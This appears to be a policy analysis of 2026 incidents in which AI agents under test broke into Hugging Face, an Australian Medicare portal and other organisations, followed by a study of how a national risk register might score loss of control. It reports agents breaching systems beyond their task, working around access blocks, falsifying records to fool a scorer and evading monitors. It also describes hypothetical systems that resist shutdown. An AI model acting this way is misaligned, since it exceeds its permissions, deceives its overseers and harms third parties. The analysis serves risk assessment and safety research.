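Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which can work through many steps on their own, and it meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. The last column of this timeline applies the UK register's definitions to what Hugging Face knew at each date:

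| Date | What happened | What Hugging Face could know | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents entered its systems, and it detected them and locked them out | Automated tools had broken in | Malicious: a cyber attack |
| 16 July | It disclosed the intrusion publicly | An AI system had done the work, but not whose | Malicious: a cyber attack |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public, that its own agents were the source | The agents came from a test, and OpenAI said it had not intended the intrusion | Non-malicious, if OpenAI was right |
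| 26 August | OpenAI and independent evaluators published their reports | What the agents were trying to achieve | Non-malicious, although the agents acted purposefully |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents used, but suggested it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely available model without such rules. In both cases it assumed there was an attacker, and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

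Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the agents had done, and it used AI tools to analyse the log in hours. But an agent cheating on a test can leave much the same log as one working for a thief. The company noticed that the software controlling the agents seemed to be based on a security research tool, which was a real clue, although criminals can use such tools too.

On 21 July, ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also described the event as a cyberattack. That was a reasonable reading of Hugging Face's disclosure, but OpenAI's announcement the same day made it out of date.

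OpenAI found the connection partly by luck. On 19 July its security monitoring detected unusual activity in its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI could have known sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and OpenAI staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

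The mistaken classification probably did little harm to Hugging Face's own response. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, which it would have had to do anyway. But it could only lock the agents out, while OpenAI could switch them off. Until someone linked the intrusion to OpenAI, agents kept running, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

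### Why the agents broke in

Each agent's task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to share messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

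The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They looked for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. The scorer made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their results.

The investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, and in August it still called this search a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 were mainly trying to do this, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. On either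 account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and no person had asked them to break into Hugging Face.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator who found only that message might have taken it for an order from a human. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

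Unlike most human attackers, these agents left a written record of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They acknowledge that the model made errors and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some records of their own actions, apparently as small experiments in deceiving the scorer.

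These problems cast more doubt on the percentages for each motive than on the basic explanation. The agents' messages, their assigned tasks and the data they looked for all point to the test as the explanation. It is less clear how training produced agents that behaved this way, which the investigation did not cover. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months.

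### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. When the portal blocked some of its requests, it found a way around the blocks. It accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

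The government's systems did not detect the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told the Australian agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by email to a public mailbox. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, five days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

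There would have been nothing to classify in a register until 10 September. After that, the government had both the news of the breach and OpenAI's explanation, so unlike Hugging Face, it did not spend time looking for an unknown attacker. If the government's monitoring had worked in June, it would have shown a visitor evading access controls and writing to a server, which would have looked like an ordinary hack.

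Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. A UK minister later spoke of "private data", which was therefore accurate only in the sense that some of the files were not public.

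OpenAI said the breach of Australia's Medicare portal was not a deliberate attack, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, no independent evaluators have published an analysis of the agent's reasoning. In late September, the Signals Directorate was still investigating what had happened and whether the agent had affected other government systems.

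### Tests by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement in July led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and told the victims on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

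Anthropic had asked the models to break into fictional targets in an isolated environment, but a misconfiguration let them reach real ones. The three models involved believed at first that they were still in a simulation. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they behaved differently from one another once they found evidence that the targets were real. Their purpose is therefore harder to judge than that of the OpenAI agents, many of which knew they were attacking a real company.

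OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the intrusions to a malfunction. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official view. ThaiCERT's notice relied on a victim's account and described a cyberattack, whereas the OECD's monitor had the developer's explanation.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, while testing seven models on cyber security challenges. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The worst, according to AISI, was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse.

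These attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone outside the test. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and reported signs of possible deception by the agents.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Isolation therefore did not fail, but the agents used the access in ways AISI had not sanctioned. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

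### Intent, purpose and misconfiguration

A person's intent, a system's purpose and a faulty set-up are separate matters, and the four cases combine them differently:

| Incident | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system pursue the intrusion purposefully? | Did someone's misconfiguration make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes, and many agents knew it was outside their task | Partly: agents exploited unknown software flaws, but OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards |
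| Medicare portal | No, according to OpenAI | Apparently, since the agent worked around refusals | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Yes, but at first the models thought the targets were simulated | Yes |
| AISI's tests | No | Yes, though the attempts failed | No: AISI chose to allow internet access |

The answers about intent need a qualification, because at Anthropic, at AISI and in OpenAI's July test, people had told the agents to hack something, though not the real organisations they went on to target. The Medicare agent's task was only to find statistics, so this is the clearest case of an intrusion that did not begin with a request to hack, even though it caused the least alarm at the time.

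Only Anthropic's incidents came from a plain misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break through controls the company had tested. OpenAI's main failures were in monitoring and acting on warnings, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation might have contained the agents, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do.

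None of these incidents approached national scale. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and the Medicare portal held no sensitive personal records. By comparison, the UK register's scenario for a cyber attack on water infrastructure involves major disruption to a large population. The incidents are evidence about how agents behave and how victims interpret their actions, but not about how much damage a severe loss of control would do.

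The 2026 incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how often such intrusions happen. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The rates are not comparable, because AISI had given its agents internet access and counted failed attempts. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them. An assessor who counted only the intrusions that victims had noticed would have missed the Medicare breach and two of Anthropic's three incidents. Until 20 July, the assessor would also have counted the Hugging Face incident as an attack.

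## Is loss of control a malicious or a non-malicious risk?

In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into real systems although, as far as anyone knows, no person wanted them to. Their operators could still switch them off. If operators could not switch off a more capable system, officials would have to decide whether to assess the risk as malicious, like a cyber attack, or as non-malicious, like a dam failure. The right choice depends on how people lose control, and neither of the UK's methods works as it stands for the scenario that worries researchers most.

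### What the term covers

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Control is lost when a system operates outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response framework on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. The difference also matters for a risk register, because emergency planners can prepare for recovery only if it is possible.

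Like the House of Lords briefing, the 2025 edition distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Its case for concern about the passive form, in which people stop supervising, rests partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends. Competition can make the problem worse, since a company that checks everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

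In the active form, the system undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing. Someone might design or instruct it to do so because they want to cause harm, want to protect the system from interference, or believe that AI should replace humanity. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession". One person with a capable enough system could tell it to resist all interference and ignore later orders. There is little evidence about how many people would want to do this.

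If the cause is misalignment instead, the misalignment sometimes comes from a badly chosen reward. In one experiment, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, with invented quotations. Sometimes a system learns the wrong goal even though the training was good. Researchers rewarded another system for collecting a coin in a video game, but they always put the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

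Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and discuss some passive scenarios under systemic risks. Their section on loss of control also covers systems that someone has deliberately directed to undermine control, possibly out of malice, so its placement under malfunctions is weak evidence that a register should classify the risk as non-malicious.

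Other definitions are wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that this definition could already include a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude that case, because the user easily regained control.

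### How severe are the scenarios?

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two involved disrupted infrastructure, two involved an engineered pandemic, and one each involved a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

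They grade loss of control into three degrees:

- deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but costs less than about $1.4 billion
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

The $1.4 billion is the American Strategic National Risk Assessment's $1 billion threshold for a cyber attack on data, adjusted for inflation.

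They meant to grade each scenario by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. However, they used the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent, or ruinous but brief. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives an example of the first kind in computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

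The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, which would score 5 for economic cost in the UK register. The incidents of 2026 would score very low on the same scale, if they scored at all. A national register would need a scenario in the bounded range between them, where the damage is serious but a government still exists to respond.

### Trying the malicious method

Suppose again that an AI system running a large data centre locks out its operators because their next command would end its task. The developer had rewarded the system for finishing tasks, and it had learned to treat interruptions as obstacles. The lockout lasts a week and takes public services offline across the country. To assess this as an attack, British officials would need to estimate intent, capability and vulnerability.

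It is unclear whose intent assessors should assess. The Cabinet Office describes malicious threats as coming from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". The 2015 method in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* refers to the willingness of "individuals or groups" to carry out attacks. Here the developer, the owner and the operators all wanted the data centre to keep working. An assessor who enters zero for intent and multiplies the three terms gets a likelihood of zero, however capable the system is and however badly the operators have protected their controls.

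The assessor could replace intent with propensity, which is how often a system uses its abilities in ways that conflict with what people want. Propensity describes behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether the system has wishes. It also behaves differently from intent in the arithmetic. A terrorist group makes a few decisions about whether to attack, whereas an AI system may face the same situation thousands of times. Suppose tests show that the system tries to block one shutdown in 10,000, and operators across the country will shut down copies of it 50,000 times in the next two years. The expected number of attempts is five, and the chance of at least one is:

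1 − 0.9999^50,000 = 99.3%

An attempt is almost certain, even though the system behaves well 99.99% of the time. If one attempt in a thousand leads to a week-long national lockout, the chance of a lockout in two years is about 0.5%, which gives a likelihood score of 2.

That figure is reliable only if the system behaves in tests as it does in real use. Engineers can put an AI system in the same situation repeatedly, which no intelligence agency can do with a terrorist group. But according to Bengio and colleagues, leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments models scored lower on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use. The 2025 edition compares this to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. If the system blocked shutdowns ten times as often in real use as in tests, the chance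 of a lockout would be just under 5%, and the score would be 3.

Capability tests are more useful. Evaluators can test whether a system can deceive people, evade monitoring, carry out long plans or copy itself to another computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that tracking these abilities can make assessments of loss of control more concrete. Guidance for assessors, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, already treats a change in "an attacker's capability or intent" as evidence for adding a risk, and a jump in a model's test results would be a similar change.

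But researchers do not agree on which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control, and the results go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require. By that summer, agents had worked for hours or days with little supervision. Those agents did not escape control for good, so they don't refute the judgement, but an assessor could not safely have relied on it for two years.

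Vulnerability also carries over. The one large difference is that a hacker has to get into the data centre, while the AI system is already inside, with passwords its operators gave it. The assessor would therefore look at how critical the equipment is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. Apollo Research adds that a system might exploit weaknesses to gain more access than people intended. Still, the owner chooses much of this vulnerability and can reduce it by withdrawing permissions.

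### Trying the non-malicious method

The method for accidents and natural hazards relies on records and models. There is no record of a catastrophic loss of control, and a short period without one is weak evidence of how likely it is. Suppose capable agents have been in use for three years without a national lockout. If lockouts happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. So the record barely rules out a rate that would score 5, and it is also consistent with a rate of once in 10,000 years, which would score 1.

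Engineers often lack records of the disaster itself, so they break it into steps and estimate each one. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found that every stage of this approach fails for loss of control. Researchers have no agreed list of steps, no precedents from which to take numbers, and no mature tests of propensity. Analysts of AI-enabled cyber attacks, by contrast, can use a standard list of attackers' techniques and decades of threat intelligence. Accidents are usually easier to model than malicious acts, but here analysts have better material for the malicious risk than for loss of control, the supposed accident.

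Another problem with methods that trace a disaster to a broken part is that the data centre may contain no broken part.

Even a well-measured rate might not last once engineers add a safeguard. If two monitoring programs each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the system can work out which actions both programs miss, and takes only those, they will miss everything it does. Bengio and colleagues give some evidence for this kind of response. They report that when developers penalise models for trying to evade oversight, the models may learn to produce outputs that the monitors don't catch.

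AI systems are easier to test than human attackers in one respect, because a given version of a model keeps the same learned tendencies until someone retrains it. Engineers can therefore measure how it reacts to a new safeguard before they depend on that safeguard. A rate measured this way might hold for months, but it is unlikely to hold for the five years that the register uses for accidents, because operators will have replaced the model several times by then.

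### The case for calling it an accident

The register's distinction depends on intent, and nobody in the data centre intended harm. On this view, the complications above are reasons to improve the method but do not change the category. The lockout is a product failure with an unusual mechanism. The developer should have chosen a better reward, and the owner should have kept a way to cut the power. Calling the system a hostile actor might also let both companies avoid blame by presenting them as victims of a crime.

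Pandemics show that a non-malicious risk can resist efforts to control it. A virus spreads, mutates and may escape the immunity that a vaccine provides, yet the UK government assesses pandemics without considering anyone's intent. Its 2026 score for pandemics is 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

The comparison fails in two respects. Epidemiologists can study several pandemics from the past century or so, but there have been no national AI lockouts. A virus also cannot look for gaps in a quarantine plan. Its mutations are random, and those that happen to help it spread become more common. An AI system might read the plan, find a gap and use it on the first attempt, as a human opponent would. Pandemics therefore support the claim that a risk can be adaptive without being malicious, but they do not show that pandemic methods would work for AI.

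The word "malfunction" can also mislead. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system fails in some other way. A bug that freezes the data centre's controls would be a pure malfunction, and engineers could treat it like any other bug because it wouldn't change the passwords again after they had reset them.

### The case for calling it a threat

People who would call loss of control a threat put more weight on what the system does than on why it does it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a system that pursues the wrong goal may have a reason to evade its overseers. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Survival isn't one of its goals, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

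If this is right, responders need the methods they would use against an intruder. They should expect the system to counter their repairs, and they should protect their messages from it and look for other places it might be running. An emergency plan that assumed an accident might leave all of this out. In 2025, the head of MI5 raised similar concerns about AI systems that might evade human control.

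The closest human comparison is the insider threat, an employee or contractor who misuses access the organisation gave them. Like the AI system, an insider doesn't have to break in, may know how the monitoring works and can behave well for months. Some of the defences are the same, such as giving each worker only the access they need and requiring two people to approve a dangerous command.

An insider usually has a motive that investigators can recognise, such as money, a grudge or pressure from a foreign state. Employers can interview and vet staff, and the prospect of prison deters some of them. None of this works on software. An AI system can also run as thousands of copies with the same flaw, so they could all misbehave at once. However, its owner can test it far more intrusively than any employee would accept, and can read its written reasoning, though this may not reflect how it actually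 reached a decision. The comparison with insiders is a good argument for using security methods, but a weak one for the label "malicious", which applies to insiders because they want something harmful.

The evidence for goal-directed behaviour also has limits. The 2025 edition notes that nobody can directly observe an AI system's "goals". Some mathematical models that predict power-seeking make the false simplifying assumption that a system is equally likely to learn any lesson that fits its training. Assessors can plan for a system that behaves as if it had a goal, but the theory does not prove that one will.

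### The case for dividing the scenarios

Much of the disagreement disappears if officials stop treating loss of control as one risk. If a person orders a system to resist shutdown in order to hurt the country, the method for assessing malicious risks works almost unchanged, because intelligence agencies can assess that person's intent and the AI system is part of the person's capability. There is no attacker when staff gradually stop checking a system, so the danger is closer to a chronic risk.

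Some human decisions are harder to classify as malicious or non-malicious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that someone could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues suggest that, as people become emotionally attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the systems' restrictions for ethical reasons. Such a person acts deliberately but may sincerely believe that nobody will get hurt, so the release would be neither an accident nor the work of a "malign actor".

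An event can also change from malicious to non-malicious. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to shut down a bank's payments until the bank pays a ransom. The bank pays and the criminal tells the agent to stop, but it carries on. The attack was malicious when it started, but once the ransom is paid, nobody wants the payments to stay offline. Arresting the criminal would no longer end the shutdown, although police might still need the criminal to explain how the agent works.

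Dividing the scenarios is sensible and lets a register deal with several of them now. It does not settle the data centre case, in which no person gave a harmful order. Researchers have studied this kind of scenario most.

### The case for saying it is neither

The UK's two methods rest on the assumption, reasonable until recently, that only people pursue aims in a way that matters for national emergencies. Assessors look for a person behind purposeful behaviour, and if they find none, they estimate how often the event happens. A misaligned AI system behaves purposefully without human intent behind it, so the attack method, which requires that intent, doesn't fit. The accident method doesn't fit either, because it doesn't include the estimate of behaviour needed to assess such a system.

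The split between malicious and non-malicious risks matters more than the register's themes, because it determines the questions that assessors ask and the period they consider. Officials could reply that every classification has awkward cases and that the register already tolerates some. For example, it lists malicious drone incidents under accidents and systems failures, and planners seem to manage. But that is a matter of themes, which mostly help readers find entries, so an awkward label does little harm if the entry describes the danger properly.

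The split is also more useful for dividing work than for describing the world. Intelligence analysts know about hostile people and engineers know about dams, but neither group is obviously responsible for a system that finds its own way around a safeguard, so the gap is partly a lack of expertise.

### Looking for inadequate control instead of a culprit

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method from safety engineering, doesn't require a decision about intent. It treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI. It stresses that an AI system can work exactly as its developers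 trained it and still create a hazard.

The practical technique is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages, which for the data centre might go like this:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is a week without public services, and the hazard is an AI system whose access the operators cannot withdraw in time.
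2. Draw the control structure. The operators send commands to the AI system, the AI system controls the servers, and alarms and logs tell the operators what is happening.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe. The operators might never send the shutdown command, might send it too late, or might send it through a channel that the AI system controls.
4. Work out how that could happen. If the monitoring program takes 30 minutes to report a problem and the AI system can change every password in five, the command will always arrive too late.

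The 25-minute gap is equally dangerous whether a hacker has taken over the AI system, the system is misaligned, or an operator gave it a careless instruction. A separate command line that the AI system cannot reach would help in all three cases. The method also covers events in which no AI system takes control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, for example if a maintenance agent corrupted the records that engineers needed to run a network.

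Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study an imaginary AI company that uses coding agents internally. They based the company on documents published by real companies and regulators. These documents described technical controls, such as restricted access, in some detail but were vague about who was in charge. For instance, they named someone who could widen an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to narrow it. The companies may have such a person without having said so, but an outsider could not check.

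These methods don't produce a likelihood, which seriously limits their use in a risk register. They can show that the shutdown command would arrive too late, but not how often anyone will need to send it. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address alignment, and leave open whether it would apply to AI much more capable than today's. If a system falsified the logs, an analyst could add false logs to the diagram but would have little basis for predicting what the system would try next.

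STPA is therefore more useful for writing the scenario in a register entry than for scoring it. It can show the risk owner which permissions and delays matter, and testers can then focus the capability tests on whether current systems could exploit them.

### Which scenarios fit which category?

| How people lose control | Best fit | What remains awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders a system to resist shutdown in order to cause harm | Malicious | The system may carry on after the person wants it to stop |
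| Someone releases a system for ethical reasons | Neither | The act is deliberate, but the person means no harm |
| Staff gradually stop supervising a system | Non-malicious, as a chronic risk | It could end in a sudden emergency |
| A bug stops operators from shutting a system down | Non-malicious | There are few records of similar failures |
| A misaligned system resists its operators | Neither | No person intends the harm, but the system may respond to defences |

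The misaligned system is literally non-malicious, because nobody means any harm. But if officials had to assess it with one of the existing methods, the malicious one would need fewer changes. They could replace intent with propensity, estimate capability from tests, and judge vulnerability by the system's permissions. The malicious method's two-year window would also fit better, because AI changes at least as quickly as the threats from human attackers.

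## Has anyone scored loss of control on a register's scales?

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that wants its government to pass an AI Act, has come closest to doing this. In August 2025 it published a survey in which 64 experts rated five threats from AI, using a method adapted from the UK's risk register. The experts put the chance that loss of control would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years at 10–20%. The researchers compared this to the UK's score for a pandemic, but the two scores measure different things.

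### The Australian study

Australia has no national risk assessment of its own, so the researchers borrowed the UK's scales. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, defines the five threats:

- unreliable agent actions: an AI agent pursues the goal its user intended but does so incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test
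- unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend, for example by breaking into confidential databases when asked for market research
- open-weight misuse: someone removes the safety features from a model that anyone can download
- access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives people specialised knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon
- loss of control: a system escapes human control, for example by copying itself or improving itself repeatedly

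For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause moderate or greater harm within five years, how severe the harm would be, and whether the government's current measures were adequate. Moderate harm began at about nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million (roughly £10 million) in economic cost.

| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs if it happened | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
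|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats but the most dangerous. Their median rating of its impact was "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion in costs), and 54% of them chose that level.

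The 10–20% range makes the experts seem closer to agreement than they were. The range is probably a band from a scale like the PHIA yardstick, because the study's figure for dangerous capabilities, 40–50%, matches the yardstick's range for "realistic probability". If the median answer falls within the 10–20% band, at least half the experts put the chance at 20% or less, while almost a fifth put it at 55% or more.

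Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) says the experts came from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but does not explain how the researchers chose them. The selection matters because people who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, and because the finding that current measures are inadequate supports the law that the charity recommends.

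The definitions also overlap. In the data centre lockout, the AI system competently pursues a goal nobody intended, which is an unauthorised action, but it also escapes human control, which is loss of control. Almost half the experts thought harm from unauthorised actions likely, but fewer than a fifth thought so for loss of control, so an assessor's likelihood rating for a lockout depends heavily on which definition they apply.

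### Is loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

The researchers wrote about their own study in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). Using the UK's assessment as a benchmark, they described losing control of AI as comparable to a pandemic "in likelihood and consequence". The UK register gives a pandemic a 5–25% chance in five years and a catastrophic impact. A 10–20% chance and a catastrophic median impact would put loss of control in the same cell of the matrix.

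However, the 10–20% is the chance of any harm above a low threshold, whereas the UK scores one severe scenario. The study's "moderate" level has the same range of deaths as the UK's second-lowest impact score, which the UK government calls "limited". By contrast, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an entry in an earlier edition of the register, describes a scenario in which about 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die. If officials instead estimated the chance that infectious disease would kill more than nine people in five years, it would be close to 100%, because seasonal flu does that every winter.

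A fairer comparison would use the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, but the two medians cannot supply it. Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Chance of moderate or greater harm | Expected impact | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | catastrophic | 2% |
| B | 15% | moderate | 0% |
| C | 60% | catastrophic | 60% |

The median likelihood is 15% and the median impact is catastrophic, but none of the three puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. The median chance of catastrophe is 2%, which would score 3 instead of 4.

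The real answers may not follow this pattern. If 54% of harmful losses of control were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 5–11%, and the score would still be 4. But 54% is the share of experts who chose that level, not the probability that a harmful loss of control is catastrophic. With a 15% chance of moderate or greater harm, the score falls to 3 if fewer than a third of such events are catastrophic. This is quite possible, because small accidents usually outnumber large ones.

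The impact scores are not very comparable either. Because the top score has no upper limit, a loss of control that killed 1,100 people would get the same score as a pandemic that killed more than 700 times as many. Both the press release and the article also describe some harms as annual totals. A thousand deaths from bad medical advice, spread over a year, would not need the emergency response that the UK register is meant to prepare for.

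The study shows that many of these experts take loss of control seriously as a national risk, but not that a catastrophic loss of control is as likely as a severe pandemic.

### Converting 10–20% to the UK's time windows

The study assesses every threat over five years, including open-weight misuse, which the UK would assess over two years because someone intends harm. The experts therefore did not have to decide whether loss of control is malicious, and readers can compare the likelihoods of the five threats directly. They cannot compare them directly with the UK's likelihoods for attacks, which cover only two years, yet the researchers write that all five threats exceed traditional risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

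At a constant rate, a 10–20% chance in five years converts to two years as follows:

- lower end: 1 − 0.90^(2/5) = 4.1%
- upper end: 1 − 0.80^(2/5) = 8.5%

Loss of control would therefore score 4 if officials classed it as non-malicious. If they classed it as malicious, its two-year score would be 3 if the five-year chance was below about 12%, and 4 otherwise. The score for access to dangerous capabilities would fall from 5 to 4, because a 40–50% chance over five years becomes 18–24% over two.

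The constant rate is a weak assumption for AI, because an expert who expects rapid progress will think most of the danger lies in the later years. Suppose the danger doubles every year. If the first year has one part of the risk, the five years have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 parts, and the first two years have only three of them. The two-year chance then depends on when the window starts:

| Assumption | Two-year window | Chance | Malicious score |
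|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Any two years | 4.1–8.5% | 3 or 4 |
| Danger doubles every year | First two years | 1.0–2.1% | 3 |
| Danger doubles every year | Third and fourth years | 4.0–8.3% | 3 or 4 |

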